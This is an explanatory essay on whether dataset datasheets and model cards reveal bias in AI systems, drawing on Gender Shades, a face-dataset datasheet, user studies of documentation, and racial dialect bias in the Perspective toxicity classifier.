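# Datasheets and model cards as tools for finding bias, and the criticism that they leave out the knowledge of affected communities

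## What dataset and model documentation is, and the two claims made about it

Datasheets and model cards are structured documents in which the makers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system describe its data and models. A datasheet answers set questions about why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others may use it. A model card gives a trained model's intended uses, its test results for different groups of people and its known limits. Researchers at universities and technology companies proposed these formats and several similar ones in 2018 and 2019, partly so that developers would notice bias before a system harmed anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still repeats the advice that every dataset should come with a datasheet, and adds that no organisation should admit a training dataset to its registry without one.

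### Datasets, models and two kinds of bias

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs or restaurant reviews. Many datasets also include labels, which are answers that people or software have attached to the examples, such as "smiling" for a photograph or a star rating for a review. To train a model, developers run a program on the examples and adjust its internal numbers until its output closely matches the labels. The trained model can then label new, unlabelled examples. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* that developers are using past answers to forecast the future, so any unfairness in those answers tends to return in the forecasts.

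"Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) applies the word only to computer systems that systematically and unfairly disadvantage some people. A random glitch is not bias under this definition, and neither is a regular difference with no unfair result.

Some bias consists of unequal error rates. Speech recognition, for example, works better for speakers who resemble the people in the training recordings, so a person with a less common accent spends more time correcting a dictated message. Other bias lies in how a system portrays people. Bender and Friedman mention a program that scored reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It scored reviews of Mexican restaurants lower than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings, because the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words in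 the text used to build the program. This association is demeaning and also produces wrong scores, so the two kinds of bias overlap.

A group can also be missing from a system's output. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an image generator that drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and almost only men after the company filtered the training images. An error rate would not have caught this, because no single picture of a male chief executive is a mistake. OpenAI later changed how the system handled prompts that don't specify race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in the company's own evaluation, users were then twelve times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

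There are several kinds of error rate. Suppose a program sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. Its false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that it marks as smiling, so if it marks 7 of 100 unsmiling faces as smiling, the rate is 7%. Its false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. Which rate matters more depends on a person's relation to the system. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of surveillance, where the people running the cameras may want few misses, while the people being filmed may want few false alarms.

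Disaggregated evaluation means computing such rates separately for each group instead of as one average. The groups can be simple (women, men) or intersectional, combining characteristics (older women, younger men).

### Gender Shades

The best-known demonstration that an average can hide differences between groups came just before the documentation proposals. In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that predict a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The two existing collections of test photographs they examined were of little use because 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects were lighter-skinned. So they assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical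 scale.

Across all the portraits, the programs were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time, which a company could easily present as good enough to sell. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) broke the results down by skin type and gender. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% with Microsoft's program, 34.5% with Face++ and 34.7% with IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, it never exceeded 0.8%. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but at least 61% of the errors.

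The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and steadier poses, which might have explained the pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where image quality was consistent and the parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The cause is less certain, and they allow that skin colour may stand in for face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

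Nothing the three companies had published would have warned a customer. Their documentation gave no performance figures on existing gender benchmarks and did not mention training data. Microsoft conceded in its description that its methods "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use.

Mitchell and colleagues gave this omission as a main reason for proposing model cards. They also noted that such failures had been discovered after release, when the people affected reported them. Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had begun her work because face software failed to detect her face. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps between demographic groups persist in the US standards institute's tests of face recognition.

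### The main formats

Most of the proposals are based on older practices. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), which first circulated as a draft in March 2018, follows the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Holland and colleagues drew on food labels. Bender and Friedman drew on psychology and medicine, which require researchers to describe the populations they study; their data statement records whose speech or writing a language dataset contains and who labelled it. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) adapts the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard.

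Two more formats followed. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) offered a shorter, structured summary of a dataset, and Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) described all the models that together rank posts on Instagram.

| Format | Year and source | Object described | Writer | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 2018, Gebru and colleagues | A dataset of any kind | The dataset's creators | The creators themselves and people choosing a dataset |
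| Nutrition label | 2018, Holland and colleagues | A dataset in table form | Anyone, partly with software | Data specialists |
| Factsheet | 2018, Arnold and colleagues | An AI service, which may contain many models | The supplier | Customers, mostly developers |
| Data statement | 2018, Bender and Friedman | A language dataset | Its creators, and researchers who use it | Developers, researchers and users |
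| Model card | 2018, presented 2019, Mitchell and colleagues | One trained model | The model's developers | Developers, buyers, policymakers and affected individuals |
| Data card | 2022, Pushkarna and colleagues | A dataset, in summary | The team that made it | People who decide on its use and can call on technical expertise |
| System card | 2022, Meta | A whole AI system | The company that built it | Experts and non-experts |

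"System card" has since become the usual name for the long report on tests and safeguards that an AI laboratory publishes with a major model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is an early example. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Bias takes up a small part of such a report. In one 2026 system card from Anthropic, the section on bias and integrity is about six pages long and covers political even-handedness, a question-answering benchmark for bias, and elections.

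The formats differ most in their intended readers. Mitchell and colleagues include people affected by a model among the readers of its card, and hope they could use it to pursue remedies. Gebru and colleagues intend datasheets for dataset creators and users, and say only that datasheets may also be valuable to affected communities, meaning the people a system judges or describes, or whose data it uses. Pushkarna and colleagues restrict data cards to readers with access to technical expertise, and recommend a different kind of explanation for ordinary users of a product.

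The word "stakeholder", common in this literature, obscures the difference. For Bender and Friedman, it includes people who never use a system, such as those whose web pages a search engine hides. In a company's design workshop, it is more likely to mean engineers and managers.

There is near agreement that the people who build a dataset or model should write its documentation. Gebru and colleagues expected the effort of answering the questions to make creators reconsider their choices, so they wanted a person to do the writing and said outright that it should not be automated. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work that uses a language model to draft the cards. This may produce a complete card, but the developers will not have thought through their choices by writing it.

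### Documents and audits

An audit tests the system, while a document contains what its writers looked for and decided to record. Gender Shades was an audit that required only public access to the companies' programs.

The sample card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a smile detector illustrates the difference. They tested the detector by gender and age on a public collection of celebrity photographs. They knew that skin type was a likely source of error, but they did not test for it because the collection had no skin type labels, and they listed this gap among the card's caveats. Readers can learn from the card that the test was not done, but not whether the detector makes more errors for some skin types. An auditor could find out quickly by running the detector on photographs labelled by skin type.

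Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, concede that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and they list third-party audits as a separate tool. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed datasheets, say that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains. Even honest figures can be hard to check because, as *Eval Factsheets* (2025) points out, the model card format has no structured place to record how developers obtained them.

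Documents and audits affect each other, and a description of a dataset can prompt an audit. Other researchers had estimated that a standard collection of celebrity faces was 77.5% male and 83.5% White, which gave Buolamwini and Gebru reason to doubt that an accuracy of 97.35% on that collection applied to everyone else.

A document can also guide an audit by recording what the developers meant the system to do and where they set the cut-off between a yes and a no. Buolamwini and Gebru had no such guidance, and the companies did not even explain whether "gender" meant identity or biological sex. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, and lists internal and third-party auditing among the practices that good documentation improves.

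A document can also take the place of an audit. For a declaration of conformity, the supplier runs the tests, whereas certification requires an outside laboratory. Arnold and colleagues worried that suppliers would pick flattering test conditions, and wanted common standards to set the metrics. They argued that if the metrics were defined precisely enough for customers to reproduce the results, the industry could avoid the "onerous requirement of third-party testing". This is sensible for customers, but a woman whom a facial analysis program misclassifies is usually not the customer, and she has neither the test data nor a contract with the supplier.

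### Two claims about documentation

Advocates claim that documentation reveals bias in two ways. Writing the document should prompt developers to look for problems, since a heading for results by group is awkward to leave empty, and other people who read it should be able to reject a dataset or model that does not suit their purpose. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the early proposals offered little evidence for either. Of the 37 formats that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, only eight came with any empirical evidence about their use.

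Critics claim that documentation leaves out marginalised knowledge. They mean what people with little institutional power know from their own lives, languages or traditions, which institutions tend not to accept as evidence. Developers fill in a template with the categories they already have, which may be few. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, finds that researchers mostly understand bias narrowly, focusing on gender.

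The two claims are compatible. A template could expose every gap between the groups its writers think to compare and still miss harms that fit none of its headings. The disagreement is over how many harms are missed this way, and whether better questions would be enough to find them or different people would also have to answer the questions.

Affected people can be included or left out at three points. The first is the design of the template, when someone decides which facts it will cover. Bender and Friedman's data statement includes the native language and socioeconomic status of the people who labelled the data. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that their general questions might not capture these details.

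A datasheet may ask how much the labellers earned, but a manager and a labeller could describe the same job quite differently, and normally only the manager's side writes the datasheet.

Finally, the founding formats give people few ways to contest a document once it is public. A model card gives an address for comments. A datasheet includes questions about whether a list of corrections exists and whether outsiders can contribute to the dataset. Holland and colleagues considered adding a comments section to a later version of their label. A person who finds a false statement about their own community in any of these documents can write to its authors, but the authors don't have to reply.

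## A datasheet for a face dataset, and an experiment on whether its readers notice bias

Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on two datasets that other people had made, a set of film reviews from Cornell University and Labeled Faces in the Wild. The second is a collection of news photographs for testing face recognition, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. Buolamwini and Gebru had faulted it for being mostly male and White. Because this skew is well known, the collection's datasheet is a fair test of the claim that answering the questions reveals bias.

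### Seven groups of questions

The template has seven parts: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A few of its questions mention unfairness, but some of the most useful ones look purely technical.

In the motivation section, creators state why they made the dataset and what gap they wanted to fill. Their answers help a reader spot a mismatch between the original purpose and a new one. The Amherst researchers built their collection for pair matching, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They wanted pictures in which nobody had controlled the pose, the lighting or the mix of people. A developer who plans to train an age-guessing program on these photographs can see that nobody selected them with age in mind.

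The questions about composition do the most to expose bias. Creators say whether the dataset is a representative sample of something larger, and whether it identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender, and in what proportions. Gebru and colleagues had to write that nobody had tested whether the film reviews were representative. For the faces, they could give a table, which repeats the estimates that Buolamwini and Gebru had relied on, 77.5% male and 83.5% White, and also lists 8.47% of the subjects as Black, 8.03% as Asian and only 1.57% as aged 20 or under. A reader can see from these figures, without training or testing a model, that a high average score could hide poor results for women, Black people or children.

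The figures come from a 2014 report by Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University, for which three crowd workers judged the age, gender and race of the person in each image. By then the dataset had been in circulation for seven years without these figures. If the Amherst team had answered a datasheet's questions about composition in 2007, it would have had to count the people in each demographic group or record that it had not.

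Even with this table, a reader could not have predicted the pattern in Gender Shades, because the table gives gender and race separately and so doesn't show how many subjects are Black women. If the share of women is the same among Black subjects as in the whole collection, Black women make up about 1.9% of it, or roughly 110 of 5,749 people. The three racial categories also add up to exactly 100%, so the crowd workers' labels had no category for anyone who is none of the three, or more than one.

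In the collection section, creators explain how they acquired the data and chose the sample. Software gathered these pictures from news articles on the web, so the dataset reflects editors' decisions about whose photograph to publish. Gebru and colleagues note that the articles may have favoured certain places, genders, ages or races. Creators also state who did the work and what they were paid. The answer here includes the crowd workers who later supplied demographic labels, but not their pay.

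To answer the preprocessing questions, creators list what they cleaned, labelled or removed. Here the list contains a possible source of bias that no demographic table could show. A program called the Viola-Jones face detector picked the faces out of the news photographs. A person then removed regions that were not faces, and faces whose names could not be established, but none of the listed steps recovers a face the program missed. Gebru and colleagues warn that the detector may make systematic errors by race, gender or age. If it missed more dark faces than light ones, for example, the missed faces were lost before anyone could count them.

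The most explicit question about bias is in the section on uses, which asks creators whether anything about the dataset could lead to "unfair treatment of individuals or groups". The section also asks whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, and the datasheet for the face dataset advises against high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement. An early draft of the template asked more bluntly whether the dataset unfairly advantaged or disadvantaged a particular social group, and it had a separate section on legal and ethical matters. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid such questions if they came all together, so the researchers spread that section's contents over the others. On legal advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. These changes probably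 got more questions answered, but they also made it easier to complete a datasheet without writing that a dataset is unfair to anyone.

The distribution section has the least to do with bias, but it covers licences and terms of use, which determine whether a warning is enforceable. Anyone can download Labeled Faces in the Wild. It has no licence, only a request to cite the original paper, so a police supplier who ignores the warning about law enforcement breaks no agreement.

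The maintenance section includes questions about corrections and outside contributions. The Amherst team keeps a list of errors, which covers mismatched pairs and wrong names, but a shortage of Black women is not an error of this kind. Accepting outside contributions would let someone from an under-represented group point out the gap or help fill it, but the datasheet's only answer on whether outsiders can contribute is "Unknown".

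### Answers that could not be recovered

Gebru and colleagues had not made the dataset and worked from published sources. From these they could not establish whether an ethics board had reviewed the project, whether anyone had told the people in the photographs about it, or whether anyone had analysed how it might affect them. The sources gave much more detail about software. The datasheet's answer on preprocessing has seven numbered steps and includes the version number of the face detector.

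Gebru and colleagues answer no to the question about consent, explaining that everyone in the dataset had appeared in the news and the images were already public. In answering the next question, about withdrawing consent, they add that nobody explicitly informed these people that their images were going into a dataset. This seems inconsistent with their earlier answer of "Unknown" to the question about notification.

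Another answer doesn't address the question. Creators must say whether the data is sensitive in any way, and the examples include data that reveals racial origins and biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify someone). The answer is that the dataset holds no confidential information, because it all came from news stories. But these are photographs of named people's faces, and the same datasheet reports their race, which can be sensitive even when it is public. If the inventors of the template could confuse "confidential" with "sensitive", a hurried product team is likely to do so too.

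The datasheet's text gives 5,749 people, but a summary table mistakenly gives 5,649. The first figure must be right, since it is the sum of the 1,680 people with several photographs and the 4,069 with one. The error is harmless, but the demographic figures have no second number to check them against, so a reader without the original data could not catch a mistake in them.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

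Stating a skew in a datasheet doesn't help if readers skim past it. In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether engineers who receive a datasheet notice problems that engineers without one miss. The experiment also appeared as a paper in 2021.

She recruited 23 people who worked with training data, through a machine learning meetup she attended, personal referrals and online forums. They averaged three and a half years of experience, and eight were students. They all got the same assignment, in which a national chain of jewellery shops wanted a program to detect faces in its shops, and then a second one to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The assignment contained several ethical problems on purpose, including shoppers' privacy and the idea of acting against people for what they might do.

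The training data were 171 photographs of faces. Boyd described them as a random sample of a larger dataset, but she had chosen them so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white. Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet. Boyd had filled in the template using the original image collection's documentation, changing some details, such as the website the pictures came from, so that nobody could look the collection up. She wrote in the datasheet that the source was heavily male and white, and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to the publication of their photographs.

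For about 25 minutes the participants worked on their own computers and said aloud what they were thinking, while Boyd recorded their screens. The interview that followed began with neutral questions about the participant's plan, moved on to what the model would be useful for, and ended with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. This order let her see at what stage each person first raised a problem.

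| First mention of any ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Four of the seven participants who raised an issue unprompted did so while reading the datasheet. The one participant who never raised an issue had been given a datasheet but had not read it.

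Boyd reports these counts without a significance test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.22, which means that if datasheets made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large more than one time in five. The result is suggestive, but a larger experiment could easily overturn it.

The gap is also smaller for biased training data, the issue that matters most here. In the dissertation's issue-by-issue table, five people with a datasheet and four without one mentioned it unprompted (p ≈ 0.68 on the same test). By the end of the interviews, the gap in the table had widened to ten against seven, but that makes 17 people, and the dissertation's text gives the total as 15. The totals for several other issues don't match either, so the breakdown isn't very reliable.

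### What the readers did with the information

In one recording, a participant without a datasheet brought up Coded Bias, Joy Buolamwini's project about bias in face recognition, within 90 seconds of starting. The same person then opened the photographs, nine out of ten of which showed white people, and judged them "almost uniformly distributed". The engineer knew that face datasets are often skewed but did not notice the skew in this one.

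One engineer, reading how the photographs had been selected, highlighted a phrase about "basic demographic representativeness", wondered how anyone had checked this, and remarked that image processing often has trouble with skin tones. Another participant read the name of the source website and reasoned that the photographs would have the same demographics as its users. A further question was how the creators had decided which images contained a face. If they had used an existing program, its errors could have entered the dataset, which is the same weakness as in the preprocessing of Labeled Faces in the Wild. Boyd counts six times when the datasheet prompted someone to raise an issue, and in three of them the person was reading about something technical. This supports Bender and Friedman's argument that a plain description of the data can lead people to think about its effects.

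An empty or negative answer can have the same result. One engineer joked while reading the datasheet and repeatedly decided that its contents were irrelevant to the task. The engineer then read that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, said "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," and began to think about privacy. If readers generally respond like this, the "Unknown" entries for Labeled Faces in the Wild are worth including.

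The document also reassured people. Another participant took its existence as a sign that others had already discussed some of the concerns. This participant still spent more than nine minutes on the ethical questions, longer than anyone else in the experiment, but a busier reader might have felt reassured and looked no further.

The engineers who noticed the imbalance disagreed about what to do. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the US population, and others wanted equal numbers from every group. One wanted them to match the population of criminals. Two considered darkening the skin in existing photographs of white people. The one with a datasheet gave up the idea after realizing that facial features differ too, while the one without a datasheet searched for ways to automate it. All four people who considered finding a different dataset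 had a datasheet. Boyd suggests that knowing where the data came from may have given them the confidence to reject it.

One participant with a datasheet was content for the program to flag innocent shoppers, because missing a thief would cost the shop more. Another, without a datasheet, asked whether a stolen $500 ring was worth a confrontation in which someone might die. These two remarks prove nothing about datasheets, but they suggest a limit. A datasheet describes a dataset, so it won't cover shoppers who are not in the dataset unless the dataset's creators foresee this use.

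### How far the experiment can be trusted

The datasheet in the experiment stated the skew outright, so Boyd measured whether engineers notice a warning that somebody has already written. The experiment does not show whether filling in the template would have led the writer to discover the problem. The Amherst researchers had no demographic figures in 2007, so a datasheet from that year might have left the composition question blank, and its readers would have had much less to react to.

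No participant was Black, so the experiment included no Black women, the group that gaps in accuracy affect most. Boyd did not ask participants about their race or gender because she worried that asking would give away the topic. Going by appearance, she judged that three were women and nine were not white. She acknowledges that she cannot say whether race or gender affected what participants noticed.

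The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. This may have led more people in both groups to object to a face recognition system for catching thieves. It does not explain the gap between the groups, since it applied to both.

The study also has some less serious weaknesses. Boyd classified the remarks herself while watching recordings that showed who had a datasheet, and some were hard to classify. For instance, she counted calling face recognition "scary" as noticing an issue, but didn't count mentioning a troubling use without objecting to it. Hal Daumé III, one of the inventors of datasheets, sat on her dissertation committee. The volunteers also had an hour set aside and no manager waiting. Ten of the 11 who had a datasheet opened it without encouragement, which surprised her, but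 three exclaimed at its length and left it before coming back later, and an employee with a deadline might not come back.

She acknowledges that both groups may have noticed problems equally often, and that those given the datasheet may only have taken it as a sign that such problems were worth mentioning. That would still be useful in a workplace, but there may be an easier way to get the same effect. By the end of the interview, all but one of the 23 participants had named at least one issue, many only after she asked. She concludes that companies could achieve a good deal by asking their engineers about ethical problems, preferably at irregular intervals so that answering "no" does not become a habit.

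### Readers who are not engineers

Many people who choose and use models have no training in how they work. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues recruited 20 analysts who used machine learning in their jobs but had not studied it, statistics or computer science at university. The analysts first read an existing model card for a program that labels sentences as positive or negative in tone. Almost half of them could not correctly say what the program did, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Readers who don't understand what a model does have little chance of judging whether it is biased, whatever the card contains.

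The analysts then tried a new version that Crisan and colleagues had designed after consulting ten experts. It used plainer language and let readers type in their own sentences and dispute the program's answers. It also showed results for sentences containing terms for groups protected by US law, such as those defined by race or gender, with a warning where the sample was small. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to understand. Practice may partly explain this, because everyone saw it second and after a demonstration.

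The redesign achieved much less on ethics. It offered ready-made sentences for testing the program on sensitive subjects, but only four analysts thought these features could stimulate discussion. One had taken "bias" to mean overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely, and had not connected it with discrimination. Another agreed that unintended uses were important but wondered how anyone could know what they were. Two objected to more detailed ethical guidance because they thought it could create a false sense of security.

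Many of the experts also objected to the original card's ethics note, which called the training data "fairly neutral". One described such notes as a "cop-out" that admits to some bias somewhere. Readers can't use an admission that vague, whereas the datasheet in Boyd's experiment named a source and described its users, which gave her participants specific facts to reason from.

Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether people notice bias when they look at the data itself instead of a document describing it. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, 769 members of the public saw samples of the training photographs for a prototype program that reads facial expressions. In some versions, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. Most participants noticed no bias when asked whether the program treated every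 racial group equally. They began to suspect it only when they saw the program make more mistakes on one group than on another. The resulting article, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), concludes that the make-up of training data is "not an effective cue" to bias for lay people.

This is a good argument for writing the skew down, and it fits the engineer who thought Boyd's photographs were evenly distributed. But in the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, especially when the unhappy faces were all Black. They saw the same photographs as everyone else and had no document to help them. Penn State says that they often noticed the problem only when their own group was the one shown as unhappy, so they were noticing a particular slight, which the white participants mostly overlooked, rather than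 skewed data in general. If the people who write datasheets resemble the white participants, they will leave out some skews because they don't notice them.

### Who answers for the people in the photographs

In the template, creators answer several questions about the people in the data: whether they were notified, whether they consented, whether they can withdraw that consent, and whether anyone has analysed the likely impact on them. The joking engineer's change of mood suggests that these questions can affect a reader even when the answer is no.

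However, the dataset's creators give all the answers. In the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the stated reason for not getting consent is that the pictures were already public. Somebody photographed outside a courtroom might reply that appearing in a newspaper once is very different from helping to train face recognition software for years, but the datasheet has no place for that reply. One of Boyd's participants made a similar point, that people who post a picture publicly don't necessarily expect everyone to use it. But the participant was an engineer, guessing at what the people in the pictures would feel.

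Gebru and colleagues recognise that dataset creators may not know enough about people, and advise them to work with experts in other fields, such as anthropologists, who are practised at collecting demographic information. Such an expert might well have improved the racial categories in the table. But an anthropologist would not know, as the people in the photographs would, that a caption had misidentified someone or that a person whom three crowd workers had labelled White would not use that word.

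At least some of the people pictured could have been asked, since every image in the dataset is labeled with the person's name, but the template does not require this. A creator can complete all seven parts, including the questions about notification and consent, without speaking to anyone in the dataset.

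## The model card of a toxicity classifier, and the dialect it did not test

The developer who fills in a model card decides which groups it compares. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated their format with two sample cards, one for the smile detector and one for Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective scores an online comment from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026). Its users included the comment section of the *New York Times*.

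### Nine headings

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card to fit on one or two pages. It has nine headings, and their card for Perspective shows what goes under each.

| Heading | What the developer writes | Entry for Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and which version it is | A neural network that Jigsaw developed in 2017 |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, and uses to avoid | Helping human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments, but not fully automated moderation |
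| Factors | Characteristics by which performance may vary | Words for frequently attacked groups, with a focus on sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and the reasons for choosing them | Pinned AUC |
| Evaluation data | What the test data are, and why the developer chose them | Artificial sentences made from templates |
| Training data | The same details, as far as the developer can share them | Proprietary, but including comments from Wikipedia and the *New York Times* with crowd workers' labels |
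| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors | Charts for versions 1 and 5 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and precautions | Five guiding values, and a decision to ignore users' histories for the sake of privacy |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test | The artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments |

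The results in a model card cover only the factors its author enters under "factors", so most of the card depends on that entry. A factor can be a group of people, an instrument (such as the type of camera) or an environment (such as dim light). Mitchell and colleagues split the heading into two prompts. Under "relevant factors", developers list everything that might foreseeably affect performance and explain how they chose these factors. Under "evaluation factors", they say which of these they tested and why they left out the rest.

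Besides skin type, the smile detector's card lists race, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors. None of these were tested, and the split lets a reader see that at once. The tests by gender and age showed that when the detector marked an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups.

Perspective's card has a single list of factors, the identity terms. Readers can't tell whether its writers considered other factors and left them out, or never thought of them.

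### Template sentences and pinned AUC

Mitchell and colleagues tested Perspective on identity terms using sentence templates with a gap for the term. In a template such as "My neighbour is ___" (an invented example), a tester can insert "gay", "Mexican" or "elderly" and see whether the score changes. Real comments are less suitable for this because some groups are mentioned disproportionately often in abuse. The original template set has about 77,000 sentences and 50 identity terms, and half of the sentences for each term are toxic.

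The card's measure, pinned AUC, builds on a common one called AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the toxic comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect program gets 1, and one that scores at random gets about 0.5.

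An AUC calculated only on comments containing the word "gay" could easily miss a bias against them. If the program added 0.3 to the score of every such comment, the toxic ones would still outrank the harmless ones and the AUC would stay high. The bias shows only when a harmless comment containing "gay" is compared with a toxic comment that doesn't contain it. Pinned AUC includes this comparison. The tester takes the comments that contain the word, adds an equally large random sample from the whole test set, and calculates the AUC of the mixture.

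Version 1 of Perspective did badly on this measure for several words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 performed much more evenly across the terms. The card gives these results as charts, but *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for versions 1 and 6 on the original template sentences. Version 1 had a pinned AUC of 0.85 for "homosexual", 0.87 for "gay" and 0.91 for "lesbian", compared with 0.98 for "heterosexual" and "American". By version 6, those three low scores had risen to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.99.

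This is a success for disaggregated evaluation, but no one found the problem through the card. Mitchell and colleagues say that some users of the first version had already noticed it and that Jigsaw had worked on a remedy. They suggest that a team with a card at launch might have caught such biases earlier. That seems likely only if the team had thought of identity terms before its users complained.

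Borkan and colleagues, who worked on Perspective at Jigsaw, pointed out a weakness in pinned AUC. The measure combines four comparisons: toxic against harmless within the general comments, the same within the comments containing the word, and two that compare toxic comments from one set with harmless comments from the other. In a balanced test set, each comparison counts for a quarter. Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay". By their formula, the comparison that exposes the bias, harmless "gay" sentences against toxic general ones, then counts for only about 17%. Version 1's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the program, and so its bias, had not changed.

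This flaw does not undermine the card's results, because the template sentences were balanced. Real comments are rarely balanced, and the team recommended reporting the comparisons separately, using the measures in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). A developer who used pinned AUC was largely limited to artificial sentences. These work well for identity terms, since a tester can replace one word with another. But a dialect affects spelling, grammar and vocabulary throughout a sentence, so replacing one word is not enough to test it.

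### Harmless remarks in African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Many, but not all, Black Americans use it, as do some other people. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for phrases in the dialect and their equivalents in general American English in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand it as equally harmless. Neither sentence contains an identity term.

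Sap and colleagues then examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train programs of this kind. Thomas Davidson and others had released about 25,000 tweets in 2017, and Antigoni-Maria Founta and others about 100,000 in 2018, all labeled by crowd workers. Software estimated the likelihood that each tweet was in the dialect, based on its words. This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in Davidson's collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in Founta's (0.35). Sap and colleagues trained a program on each collection and counted its errors by dialect.

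In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested Davidson's own collection and four others in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a classifier on each collection and ran it on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in English typical of white Americans. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the researchers could compare how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets, but not how often they were wrong.

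| Test | Training tweets | Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, wrong flags only | Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Sap and colleagues, wrong flags only | Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson and colleagues, all flags | Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson and colleagues, all flags | Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
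| Davidson and colleagues, all flags | Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Some of the gap in Davidson's test might come from real differences in how often the two groups use offensive words. To check, the researchers compared only tweets containing the same offensive word. The gap usually shrank and sometimes reversed, but most of the disparities remained. Sap and colleagues counted a flag as wrong only if crowd workers had labelled the tweet harmless. If the workers mistook harmless dialect for abuse, flags that repeated their mistake counted as correct, and the true error rate is higher than 46.3%.

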